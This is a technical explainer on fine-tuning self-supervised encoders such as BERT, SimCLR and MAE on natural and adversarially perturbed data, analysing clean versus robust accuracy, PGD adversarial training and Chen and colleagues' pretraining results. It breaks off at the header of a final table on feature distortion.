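# Fine-tuning self-supervised models on natural and adversarial data to test how well their features generalise

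## What is compared when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on natural and on adversarial data?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns to do a task made from the data itself, such as predicting a missing word, and in the process forms internal representations of its inputs, called features. This stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, fine-tuning, researchers train the network further on a smaller, labelled dataset for the task they care about.

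A pretrained network can serve many tasks if its features generalise, meaning that they stay useful on data, tasks or attacks that did not shape them. Researchers can't determine this from the network's weights, so they infer it from accuracy after fine-tuning. They compare the results of fine-tuning on natural data, which people collected without trying to make a model fail, with the results of fine-tuning on adversarial data, which a person or an algorithm made to cause a model to fail. The conclusions they can draw depend on how much of the network the fine-tuning changed, which kind of adversarial data it used, and what they tested on afterwards.

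### Pretraining, encoders and fine-tuning

For text, a standard example is the language model BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trained the network to predict them. In the sentence "my dog is hairy", for example, the word to predict might be "hairy". The training program replaces the chosen token with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time (giving "my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. They used this mixture because blank markers never occur in fine-tuning, so a network that had only made predictions at blanks would face a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. The original sentence supplies the right answer, so the task needs no annotators.

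For images, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, used a matching task. Their method, SimCLR, takes a photograph, cuts two random pieces out of it, resizes both, distorts their colours and blurs them. The network turns each of these views into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of the two views together and pushes them away from the vectors of other photographs in the same batch. For a matching pair $i$ and $j$ in a batch of $N$ photographs, the loss is

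$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is a view's vector, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs, and the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views.

A network can do well at this task without learning good features. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match them by colour alone, so they distorted the colours. When they applied only one kind of distortion, the network still matched the pairs almost perfectly, but its features did badly on classification. Researchers therefore have to test the features on another task to find out how good they are.

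For that purpose, researchers keep only the encoder, the part of the pretrained network that turns an input into features. With SimCLR, they discard the last layers, which exist only for the matching task. They then add a new classifier $h$, often a single linear layer, on top of the encoder $g$, so the model computes $h(g(x))$. Linear probing trains only $h$ and keeps the encoder frozen, while full fine-tuning trains both. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on linear probing and treated the resulting accuracy as a "proxy for representation quality". On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SimCLR reached 76.5%, matching a standard-sized network trained entirely with labels. Devlin and colleagues used full fine-tuning, adding one output layer to BERT and updating every weight. This took at most an hour per task on a single Cloud TPU (a Google accelerator), compared with four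 days of pretraining on several.

### Two kinds of adversarial data

The word "adversarial" covers two quite different kinds of data, and a result about one is not automatically a result about the other.

A perturbed example is a natural input that an algorithm has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a model err. For images, the limit usually caps the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can range from 112 to 128, a change a viewer will hardly notice. The set of changes the attacker may make is called the threat model. Because the changes are small, researchers assume that the original label still holds.

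*Trick Me If You Can* (2018) defines adversarial writing as composing questions that a specific question-answering system gets wrong but that humans can still answer. Its human writers saw the system's predictions as they edited. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and annotators looked for cases that the model would get wrong and another person would get right. No numerical limit applies to the changes a writer can make. They may alter the topic, the vocabulary or the reasoning that the question needs, and other people must confirm that the label is correct. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that models trained on such data will depend less on superficial patterns. Its randomised experiment only partly supported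 this.

Written examples are also adversarial to one particular model. The collection procedure in *Beat the AI* (2020) discarded every question that the model in the loop answered correctly, so that model scores zero on the finished set. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, it got 19.7% of the answers exactly right, which shows that some of the difficulty was specific to the original training run.

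### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Fine-tuning on written examples is ordinary training on an unusual dataset. Perturbed examples need a different procedure, because which perturbation does the most harm depends on the network's current weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

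$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an input with label $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of the data, $\delta$ for a perturbation and $S$ for the perturbations that the threat model allows. $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If $\delta$ is fixed at zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

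No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbation in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attack change each pixel value by at most 8, with a step size $\alpha$ of 2. Suppose a pixel had the value 120 in the original photograph and earlier steps have moved it to 127. The attack first computes the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if this pixel became slightly brighter. If the gradient is +0.003, the attack uses only its positive sign and adds the step size, giving 129. A gradient a hundred times larger would move the pixel just as far. Since 129 is 9 away from the original value, the projection $\Pi$ sets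 the pixel back to 128. The attack updates all pixels at once, then recomputes the gradient on the changed image and repeats the process. In training, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the limit and took seven steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step, of the full permitted size.

After the last attack step, the network trains on the perturbed image with its true label. The attack starts over the next time that image appears because the network's weights have changed. This makes training slow. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of adversarial fine-tuning for images, reports that fine-tuning with ten attack steps takes ten times as much computation as clean fine-tuning.

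Adversarial fine-tuning can update the linear classifier alone or the encoder as well, because the attack only requires a complete model. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) examined doing one after the other. Using PGD in both stages took 4.2 times as long as using FGSM in both, but raised robustness by only 0.08 points at a perturbation limit of 4 and 1.22 points at a limit of 8. But when training from random weights, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large limit overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD.

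### The four accuracies

With two kinds of fine-tuning data and two kinds of test data, a pretrained encoder yields four numbers.

| Fine-tuning data | Test on natural examples | Test on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | How well the model does the task under ordinary conditions | How much resistance the model has without any training for it |
| Adversarial | What the training for resistance costs, or adds, under ordinary conditions | How much resistance the model has after training for it |

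For perturbed examples, the left column gives clean accuracy, the share of test examples the model classifies correctly with no attack. The right column gives robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. For written examples, the right column gives accuracy on a difficult test set, and no threat model applies.

Mądry and colleagues report clean and adversarial accuracy after both kinds of training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained their network from scratch, but it shows the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. After natural training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits and 6.4% of digits under the one-step attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 98.8% and 95.6%. With self-supervised encoders, adversarial training can sacrifice much more clean accuracy for a smaller gain in robust accuracy. *Zero-Sacrifice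 Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites results for Gen-AF, an adversarial fine-tuning method that other researchers published in 2024. Gen-AF raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The attacker in that setting has the public encoder but does not know the task it will be used for, so these robust accuracies are not directly comparable with the MNIST ones.

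It is tempting to pick one of the four numbers and call it the quality of the features. None of them will bear that.

By far the most common score comes from fine-tuning and testing on natural data. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) pretrained an encoder by hiding 75% of each image and having the network reconstruct the hidden part. Full fine-tuning then gave 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The same architecture reached 82.5% when trained from scratch with a carefully tuned recipe, so pretraining accounts for 2.4 points of the score and labelled training alone could account for the rest. How much the features appear to improve also depends on the fine-tuning method. When He and colleagues deepened the decoder, which reconstructs the image, from one block to eight, linear probing accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while full fine-tuning accuracy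 rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%.

Natural fine-tuning with an adversarial test looks more promising, because any resistance must have come from somewhere other than training against the attack. Some evidence suggests that the encoder is the source. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that encoders' vulnerability on ImageNet correlates strongly with their vulnerability after linear probing on other datasets. Under a single perturbation applied to many images, MoCo v3, an encoder pretrained by a matching task much like SimCLR's, had comparatively small losses of 36% on ImageNet and 43% after probing. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the encoder may have no features that survive the attack, or it may have them and the classifier may rely on others.

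Clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning depends on the number of labelled examples. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, because the perturbations worked as extra training data. With more examples, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. An encoder might therefore look better or worse on this measure depending on the size of the dataset.

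In the remaining case, the model is both fine-tuned and tested on adversarial data, so its score combines the robustness it gained in fine-tuning with any the encoder already had. The score also depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 95.6% accuracy under a one-step attack, but 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network had 64.2% accuracy on perturbed images computed for a separately trained copy of itself, and 50.0% on images computed for the network under test, with seven steps in both cases.

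All four numbers are also limited as measures of generalisation because the test data usually resembles the fine-tuning data. Researchers address this by testing on other kinds of images as well. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tunes against one attack, which can change each pixel value by at most 4/255. It then tests on clean images, on the same threat model, on two others that cap the total change in different ways, and on images with everyday damage such as blur, snow and compression. For natural data, *DINOv3* (2025) trains linear probes on ImageNet using the features of a recent self-supervised image encoder, and also tests them on altered kinds of images. The encoder scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, 6 points higher on sketches and 13 points higher on household objects in odd positions.

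Even with the extra columns, learning about an encoder's features requires comparing it with other encoders while keeping everything else fixed, including the labelled data, the fine-tuning method, the attack and the test. The encoders compared can differ in whether their pretraining was itself adversarial. Pretraining has no labels, so the attack has to raise the pretraining loss instead, for instance by making two views of one photograph harder to match. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) points out that adversarial pretraining is often meant to improve accuracy on later tasks and not only resistance to attack, so both columns matter there too.

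### One strong feature and fifty weak ones

A small example shows how far the four numbers can diverge when the features do not change at all. Imagine a frozen encoder that outputs 51 features for an image that is either a cat or a dog. One feature is strong and averages 1.0 in the direction of the true class. The other fifty are weak and average 0.1 each. A linear classifier adds them up and goes by the sign of the total. On natural images the average total is

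$$1.0 + 50 \times 0.1 = 6$$

and the weak features supply five sixths of it.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.15. (A real attacker changes pixels, which in turn shifts the features, but the example skips that step.) The best attack pushes each feature towards the wrong class. The total drops by 51 × 0.15 = 7.65, from 6 to −1.65, so the classifier gets the typical image wrong. The attack would have little effect on a classifier that used only the strong feature, because its average score would fall only from 1 to 0.85.

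Each weak feature went from 0.1 to −0.05, so it now points to the wrong class. Such features are non-robust because they predict the label on natural data but stop doing so under small perturbations. The strong feature is robust because it still predicts the label when perturbed. Whether a feature is robust depends on the threat model. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, the weak features would all still point to the right class and the total would be 3.45.

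The example needs some noise, because averages alone don't show why anyone would want the weak features. If the features vary independently and are normally distributed around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each weak one, the accuracies are as follows.

| Classifier | Natural images | Every feature shifted by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds all 51 features | over 99.9% | 14% |
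| Uses the strong feature only | 95% | 92% |

Linear probing on natural data would end up close to the top row, since with this noise the best classifier for natural images gives all 51 features nearly equal weight. Linear probing on perturbed data would end up in the bottom row, because any weight on a weak feature now lowers accuracy. Both use the same encoder. Someone who saw only the 14% might conclude that the encoder had learned nothing robust, although it had learned the strong feature, which the weak features outweighed in the classifier. Moving to the bottom row lowers clean accuracy by about five points, because the weak features carry information about natural images.

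The example simplifies one by Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that in their version the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. Their strong feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and the attacker can shift each weak feature by at least twice its average. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. For $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right on 99% of natural examples is right on at most 19% under attack. More data does not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution, which Tsipras and colleagues chose so that no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust. Whether photographs or sentences have such a distribution is an empirical question. A drop in clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning does not settle it, because a poor training recipe or too small a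 network can produce the same drop.

Later theory has kept the basic account. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) derives that, in models linear in their features, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from the non-robust features and would vanish without them. The practical difficulty is finding robust features that can replace them without losing accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) instead studies adversarial training during pretraining, using a simplified network that adapts to a new task by reading clean labelled examples while its weights stay fixed. On a family of artificial classification tasks, a deep enough network approaches the best possible robust accuracy after adversarial pretraining, even on tasks not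 used in pretraining and without perturbed examples of the new task. After ordinary pretraining, it cannot reach this level with any amount of data. The loss of clean accuracy can remain after adversarial pretraining, even with infinite data.

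## How much robustness comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning?

To separate an encoder's own robustness from what adversarial fine-tuning adds, researchers have to vary pretraining and fine-tuning one at a time. Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Robustness* by combining three kinds of pretraining (none, standard and adversarial) with four kinds of fine-tuning (partial or full, each on clean or perturbed images).

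*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) introduced adversarial pretraining and reported robust accuracy about 10 points above the previous best. Chen and colleagues later applied it to self-supervised tasks, and their abstract reports a gain of 3.83 points over adversarial training from scratch. In their results, ordinary pretraining without adversarial examples produces most of that gain.

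### The pretraining tasks and the attack

A program can generate all three pretraining tasks from unlabelled images. Selfie, which adapts BERT's method to images, hides a few patches and trains the network to choose the right patch for a gap. Rotation turns the image by a multiple of 90 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. Jigsaw cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and trains the network to identify the new order.

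Standard pretraining uses these puzzles as they are. Adversarial pretraining replaces the classification loss in Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula with the puzzle's loss. Suppose the program rotates a photograph of a horse by 90 degrees. PGD then alters the pixels slightly to push the network towards predicting 180, and the network trains on the altered image with 90 as the correct answer.

The classifier was a ResNet-50v2, a convolutional network. Pretraining supplied the weights of its first three blocks, and the remaining layers started from random values. Partial fine-tuning froze the three blocks and trained the rest. It is more flexible than linear probing because the trainable layers can build new features from the frozen ones.

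Both stages used CIFAR-10's training images, and the scores come from its 10,000 test images. The attack was PGD, with ten steps in training, twenty in testing and a step size of 2/255. The paper gives the perturbation limit as 8/225, presumably a typo for the usual 8/255.

Each entry below gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy (both in per cent) and the number of fine-tuning epochs, or passes through the training images.

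| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, clean | 94.24 / 0.00 / 92 | 94.24 / 0.00 / 92 | 94.24 / 0.00 / 92 |
| None | Full, adversarial | 84.72 / 47.22 / 99 | 84.72 / 47.22 / 99 | 84.72 / 47.22 / 99 |
| Standard | Full, clean | 95.09 / 0.00 / 97 | 95.45 / 0.00 / 92 | 93.93 / 0.00 / 89 |
| Standard | Full, adversarial | 85.56 / 50.42 / 60 | 86.66 / 50.95 / 45 | 85.18 / 50.94 / 46 |
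| Adversarial | Partial, clean | 78.93 / 6.30 / 82 | 86.83 / 18.22 / 99 | 80.47 / 2.68 / 87 |
| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 74.30 / 37.65 / 64 | 82.32 / 45.10 / 47 | 72.76 / 32.59 / 51 |
| Adversarial | Full, clean | 94.69 / 0.00 / 86 | 94.79 / 0.00 / 92 | 93.06 / 0.00 / 93 |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 86.02 / 51.05 / 50 | 85.66 / 50.40 / 46 | 84.50 / 49.61 / 48 |

### What survives clean fine-tuning

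Every network that was fully fine-tuned on clean images scored 0.00% under attack, including the three with adversarially pretrained encoders. When Chen and colleagues froze those three encoders and trained only the later layers on clean images, the networks resisted the attack on 6.30%, 18.22% and 2.68% of test images. The encoders therefore had some robust features, but full fine-tuning did not preserve them because training on clean images does not reward robustness.

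Training the later layers on perturbed images raised those scores to 37.65%, 45.10% and 32.59%, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 to 7.7 points. The frozen encoder is the same in both cases, so the whole gain of 27 to 31 points must come from the later layers.

The table doesn't show how much of the 45.10% for Rotation depends on the encoder's adversarial pretraining, because it has no row for the same partial fine-tuning on a standard encoder. The closest substitute is a side experiment in which Chen and colleagues replaced the attack in pretraining with random smoothing, which exposes the network to random noise. After partial adversarial fine-tuning, those encoders reached 30.57% for Selfie, 34.23% for Rotation and 33.84% for Jigsaw. Encoders pretrained against an attack scored about 7 points higher than these for Selfie and 11 points higher for Rotation, but slightly lower for Jigsaw.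 Pretraining with noise is itself a mild defence, so a standard encoder might have scored even lower than the noise-trained ones.

### Splitting the 3.83 points

The headline gain comes from full adversarial fine-tuning. For that setting, the table also includes encoders with standard pretraining, so we can separate the part of the gain that comes from any pretraining from the part that requires adversarial pretraining.

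| Robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| Change with standard pretraining | +3.20 | +3.73 | +3.72 |
| Further change with adversarial pretraining | +0.63 | −0.55 | −1.33 |
| Total change | +3.83 | +3.18 | +2.39 |

For Selfie, standard pretraining supplies 84% of the gain in robustness. For the other two tasks, standard pretraining produced a larger gain than adversarial pretraining. Clean accuracy follows a similar pattern. Standard pretraining accounts for 0.84 of the 1.3 points reported in the abstract for Selfie, and Rotation with standard pretraining has the highest clean accuracy (86.66%) of any adversarially fine-tuned network in the table.

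Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If a network is right on about half of 10,000 test images, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

or 0.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 0.7 points, if their errors are independent. The 3.20 points from standard Selfie pretraining are more than four times that. The 0.63 points from making it adversarial are less than one standard error, as is the 0.55-point loss for Rotation. Because all the networks faced the same test images, the true error of a difference is probably somewhat smaller.

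However, sampling error does not include random variation between training runs, and the table gives only one figure per cell, with no measure of spread. A later paper on the same dataset, *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021), gives some idea of how large this variation is. It lists the robust accuracy of its plain adversarially trained network as 44.69% in one table and 44.01% in another, apparently from two runs of the same recipe. That 0.68-point gap is as large as the Selfie difference.

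The Jigsaw figures are also inconsistent. The main table gives 84.50% clean and 49.61% robust accuracy after adversarial pretraining and full adversarial fine-tuning, but a later table in the same paper gives 83.74% and 48.83% for what should be the same network. A third table gives a 51.17% attack success rate for this network, which matches the lower robust accuracy. If the lower figure is right, Jigsaw's robust accuracy is 2.11 points lower with adversarial pretraining than with standard pretraining, rather than 1.33. The standard Jigsaw result may also be wrong. Its 85.18% clean accuracy, 50.94% robust accuracy and 46 epochs are identical to the entry for random smoothing, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

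Chen and colleagues' data support a benefit of about 3 to 4 points from self-supervised pretraining, consistent across the three tasks. They don't support a separate benefit from making that pretraining adversarial, at least when full adversarial fine-tuning follows. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, attributing most of the robustness to adversarial fine-tuning and saying that robust pretraining mainly speeds up fine-tuning.

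### Why the shares do not add up

How much of the final 51.05% robust accuracy is attributed to each stage depends on which stage one changes first. With no pretraining and clean fine-tuning, robust accuracy is 0%. Adding adversarial Selfie pretraining first leaves it at 0%, and adversarial fine-tuning then raises it to 51.05%, so the entire gain is attributed to fine-tuning. In the other order, adversarial fine-tuning raises it to 47.22% and pretraining adds 3.83 points.

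The two stages interact, and the table allows a calculation of how much. Writing $R$ for robust accuracy, with the pretraining named first and the full fine-tuning second, the interaction is

$$R(\text{adv}, \text{adv}) - R(\text{adv}, \text{clean}) - R(\text{none}, \text{adv}) + R(\text{none}, \text{clean}) = 51.05 - 0 - 47.22 + 0 = 3.83$$

This equals the entire gain from pretraining. With full fine-tuning, pretraining contributed to robustness only when the fine-tuning was also adversarial. Crediting each stage with a percentage of the robustness hides this dependence, so it is safer to report the separate scores and the change between each pair.

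### Training time

Chen and colleagues also present adversarial pretraining as a way to reduce computation. Full adversarial fine-tuning took 99 epochs without pretraining and 46 to 50 after adversarial pretraining. But after standard pretraining, fine-tuning took 60 epochs for Selfie, 45 for Rotation and 46 for Jigsaw. Making the pretraining adversarial saved another ten epochs for Selfie and none for the other two tasks.

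The epoch counts exclude pretraining, where the attack greatly increases the compute needed per epoch. They also seem to mark the epoch of the selected checkpoint, since every run had a schedule of 100 epochs. Saving compute in fine-tuning therefore requires stopping early and knowing when to stop. An adversarially pretrained encoder could still save compute overall if many people reused it, but for Rotation and Jigsaw a standard encoder would have worked as well.

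Halving the number of epochs matters less when even one adversarial epoch on a large model takes too much compute. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls adversarial fine-tuning of an entire foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data for many uses) infeasible for this reason. It proposes training a separate network that processes each input before it reaches the foundation model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* still uses adversarial fine-tuning, and compares 40 pretrained backbones after it.

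### Combining the three tasks

The highest robust accuracy in Chen and colleagues' paper, 54.64%, comes from combining tasks. They had noticed that the three fine-tuned networks have partly different weaknesses. Attacks computed for the Selfie network made it fail on 48.95% of test images, but made the other two fail on only about 39%.

They first tried pretraining one encoder on all three tasks at once. Simply adding up the three losses gave 49.53% robust accuracy after fine-tuning, less than Selfie or Rotation alone. A second version added a term to the attack objective that favours perturbations for which the tasks' gradients point in different directions:

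$$g = \log \det (G^{\top} G)$$

Each column of $G$ is one task's gradient with respect to the pixels, scaled to length one. If two tasks' gradients have cosine $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. So $g$ is 0, its maximum, when the gradients are at right angles, and $\log 0.19$, or about −1.66, when their cosine is 0.9. This encoder reached 52.22% robust accuracy, 1.17 points above Selfie alone, but its clean accuracy was 3.02 points lower.

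Averaging the predictions of three separately fine-tuned networks worked better, giving 54.64% robust and 86.04% clean accuracy, but it required running three networks and a total of 144 epochs of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the diversity of the tasks, but averaging several networks can help however they were pretrained. The paper's main results don't include an average of three networks pretrained on the same task, which would isolate the effect of using different tasks, or an average of three with standard pretraining, which would isolate the effect of the attack.

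### A stronger attack and a closer repeat

All the main scores come from PGD attacks, which can miss perturbations that a better attack would find. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) retested the three-task encoder with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that gives more reliable scores than PGD alone. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and compared the encoder with one trained on adversarially perturbed labelled images.

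| Pretraining | Robust accuracy under PGD, full adversarial fine-tuning | Under AutoAttack, full adversarial fine-tuning | Under AutoAttack, clean linear classifier on frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three self-supervised tasks, adversarial | 51.52 | 48.13 | 16.07 |
| Labelled images, adversarial | 49.89 | 46.19 | 42.22 |

After full adversarial fine-tuning, both networks scored 3 to 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. PGD had therefore overstated their robustness, but the self-supervised encoder stayed ahead under both attacks. The choice of fine-tuning mattered far more than the choice of attack. The self-supervised encoder was 2 points ahead after full adversarial fine-tuning but 26 points behind with a clean linear classifier. Fan and colleagues then developed a contrastive method (pretraining by matching views, as in SimCLR) that closed the 26-point gap. They left out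 clean full fine-tuning, citing Chen and colleagues' finding that it cannot preserve robustness.

The comparison has no standard encoder, so it can't show whether the attack in pretraining matters. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* can't show this either, though it comes closest to repeating the original experiment, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With full adversarial fine-tuning and the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, robust accuracy was 44.01% without pretraining, 43.70% after adversarial pretraining with the same kind of perturbation, and 45.91% after pretraining with perturbations limited in overall size instead. The paper describes this as the same boost that Chen and colleagues saw, but accuracy rose only with the second kind of pretraining, which is less like theirs than the first.

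The same paper reports a larger gain without pretraining. A network trained to identify both the object and the rotation, with an attack on both answers, reached 48.11%. Adding adversarial pretraining lowered this to 47.37% or 47.16%, depending on the kind of perturbation. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that self-supervision can improve robustness to adversarial examples, and Chen and colleagues compared their two-stage method with the joint training used there. The two-stage method was 1.97 points better on clean images and 0.74 points worse under PGD, but it did better against each of 12 attacks that neither method had trained on. At least some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may therefore come from the extra task, regardless of when the network learns it.

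### When robust pretraining does matter

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) provides the strongest evidence against generalising from Chen and colleagues' small differences. Hua, Gu and colleagues took off-the-shelf ImageNet models, some trained normally and some adversarially, and fine-tuned them adversarially on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. They tried six fine-tuning methods on two architectures, ViT and Swin. Starting from an adversarially trained model gave higher robust accuracy in every combination.

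The difference between starting from a standard model and a robust one was largest when fine-tuning changed few weights. Adversarial linear probing stayed below 5% robust accuracy on both datasets with a standard model, but averaged 42.02% with a robust ViT and 45.89% with a robust Swin. Replacing the standard model with CLIP, which was pretrained on far more data but without adversarial examples, did not help.

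Hua and colleagues also measured how much of the final robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one robust model separately on clean and perturbed images, and attributed the difference in scores to adversarial fine-tuning. For Swin on Caltech256, this share was 99% with full fine-tuning, 13% with linear probing and 78% with VPT, a method that trains a linear classifier and a small set of added inputs in each layer. The same calculation on Chen and colleagues' results gives 100% for full fine-tuning and, for partial fine-tuning, 83% with Selfie, 60% with Rotation and 92% with Jigsaw.

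In each of these studies, clean full fine-tuning retains almost none of an encoder's robustness. The starting model still matters, though, even with a share of 99%. With full fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues obtained higher robust accuracy from the robust model than from the standard one, so adversarial fine-tuning must have used something in the robust model that clean fine-tuning discarded. This is the same interaction as in Chen and colleagues' table, except that here it depends on whether the pretraining was adversarial.

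Adversarial pretraining mattered much more for Hua and colleagues than for Chen and colleagues, most likely because of the data, though the architectures and pretraining tasks also differ. Chen and colleagues used the same images in both stages, so adversarial fine-tuning could teach the network whatever adversarial pretraining had taught it. Hua and colleagues started from an ImageNet model, which had already been trained on attacked versions of a large and varied set of images that the later task does not contain.

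Chen and colleagues pretrained adversarially on new images from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. When they froze the encoder and adversarially trained the later layers, robust accuracy was about 30% whether they used 30,000, 50,000 or 150,000 images. All three pretraining tasks had scored higher than that with the CIFAR-10 images themselves, so part of the frozen encoders' robustness may have been specific to those images. With full adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 49.64%, 49.66% and 50.61% for the three set sizes. They interpret this as steady growth, but almost all of the increase is between the last two sizes, and it is less than one and a half standard errors. Even the largest set did no better than standard pretraining on CIFAR-10 had done for Rotation or Jigsaw.

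## Why do a frozen encoder and a fully fine-tuned one give different verdicts?

Chen and colleagues' adversarially pretrained encoders kept some robustness while frozen, but had 0% accuracy under attack after full fine-tuning on clean images. Linear probing and full fine-tuning can also give different results on natural data without an attack, and that case has a detailed explanation.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using encoders such as CLIP and MoCo v2, which was pretrained by matching views of an image. They trained on one kind of image, such as sketches, then tested on the same kind and on a shifted kind, such as photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. They also tried a combination that trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, then fine-tunes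 everything from there.

| Accuracy (%) | Same kind of image, average of 6 datasets | Shifted images, average of 10 test sets | Trained on sketches, tested on other images | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

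Full fine-tuning did better on images like the training data, while linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely replicate the datasets used for training. Encoder quality also matters, since full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing even on shifted images with MoCo v1, an older and weaker encoder.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

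Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a model simple enough to analyse. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into $k$ features, and the classifier, or head, is a vector $v$, so the prediction is $v^{\top}Bx$. The task is to predict a number, with squared error as the loss. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct answers, the gradient that updates the encoder is

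$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, and the last factor makes the gradient's effect on $Bu$ zero. Features for inputs in that direction therefore keep their pretrained values. Features for inputs like the training data do change, and the head adapts to those changes. On a shifted input, the head then receives features that have not changed to match.

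Adding numbers to their two-dimensional example illustrates this. Each input has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and the correct answer is $a+b$. The model computes $v(pa+qb)$, where the encoder supplies $p$ and $q$ and the head supplies $v$. Pretraining has already found the perfect feature, $p=q=1$, so only $v=1$ is left to learn. In all the training examples, $b$ is zero.

Linear probing finds $v=1$ and is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $p$ together until their product is 1, but never changes $q$, because $b$ is always zero in training. With very small steps, $p^2-v^2$ stays constant, which determines the final values of $v$ and $p$.

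| Head's starting value | Final $v$ | Final $p$ | Answer for $a=1, b=0$ | Answer for $a=0, b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
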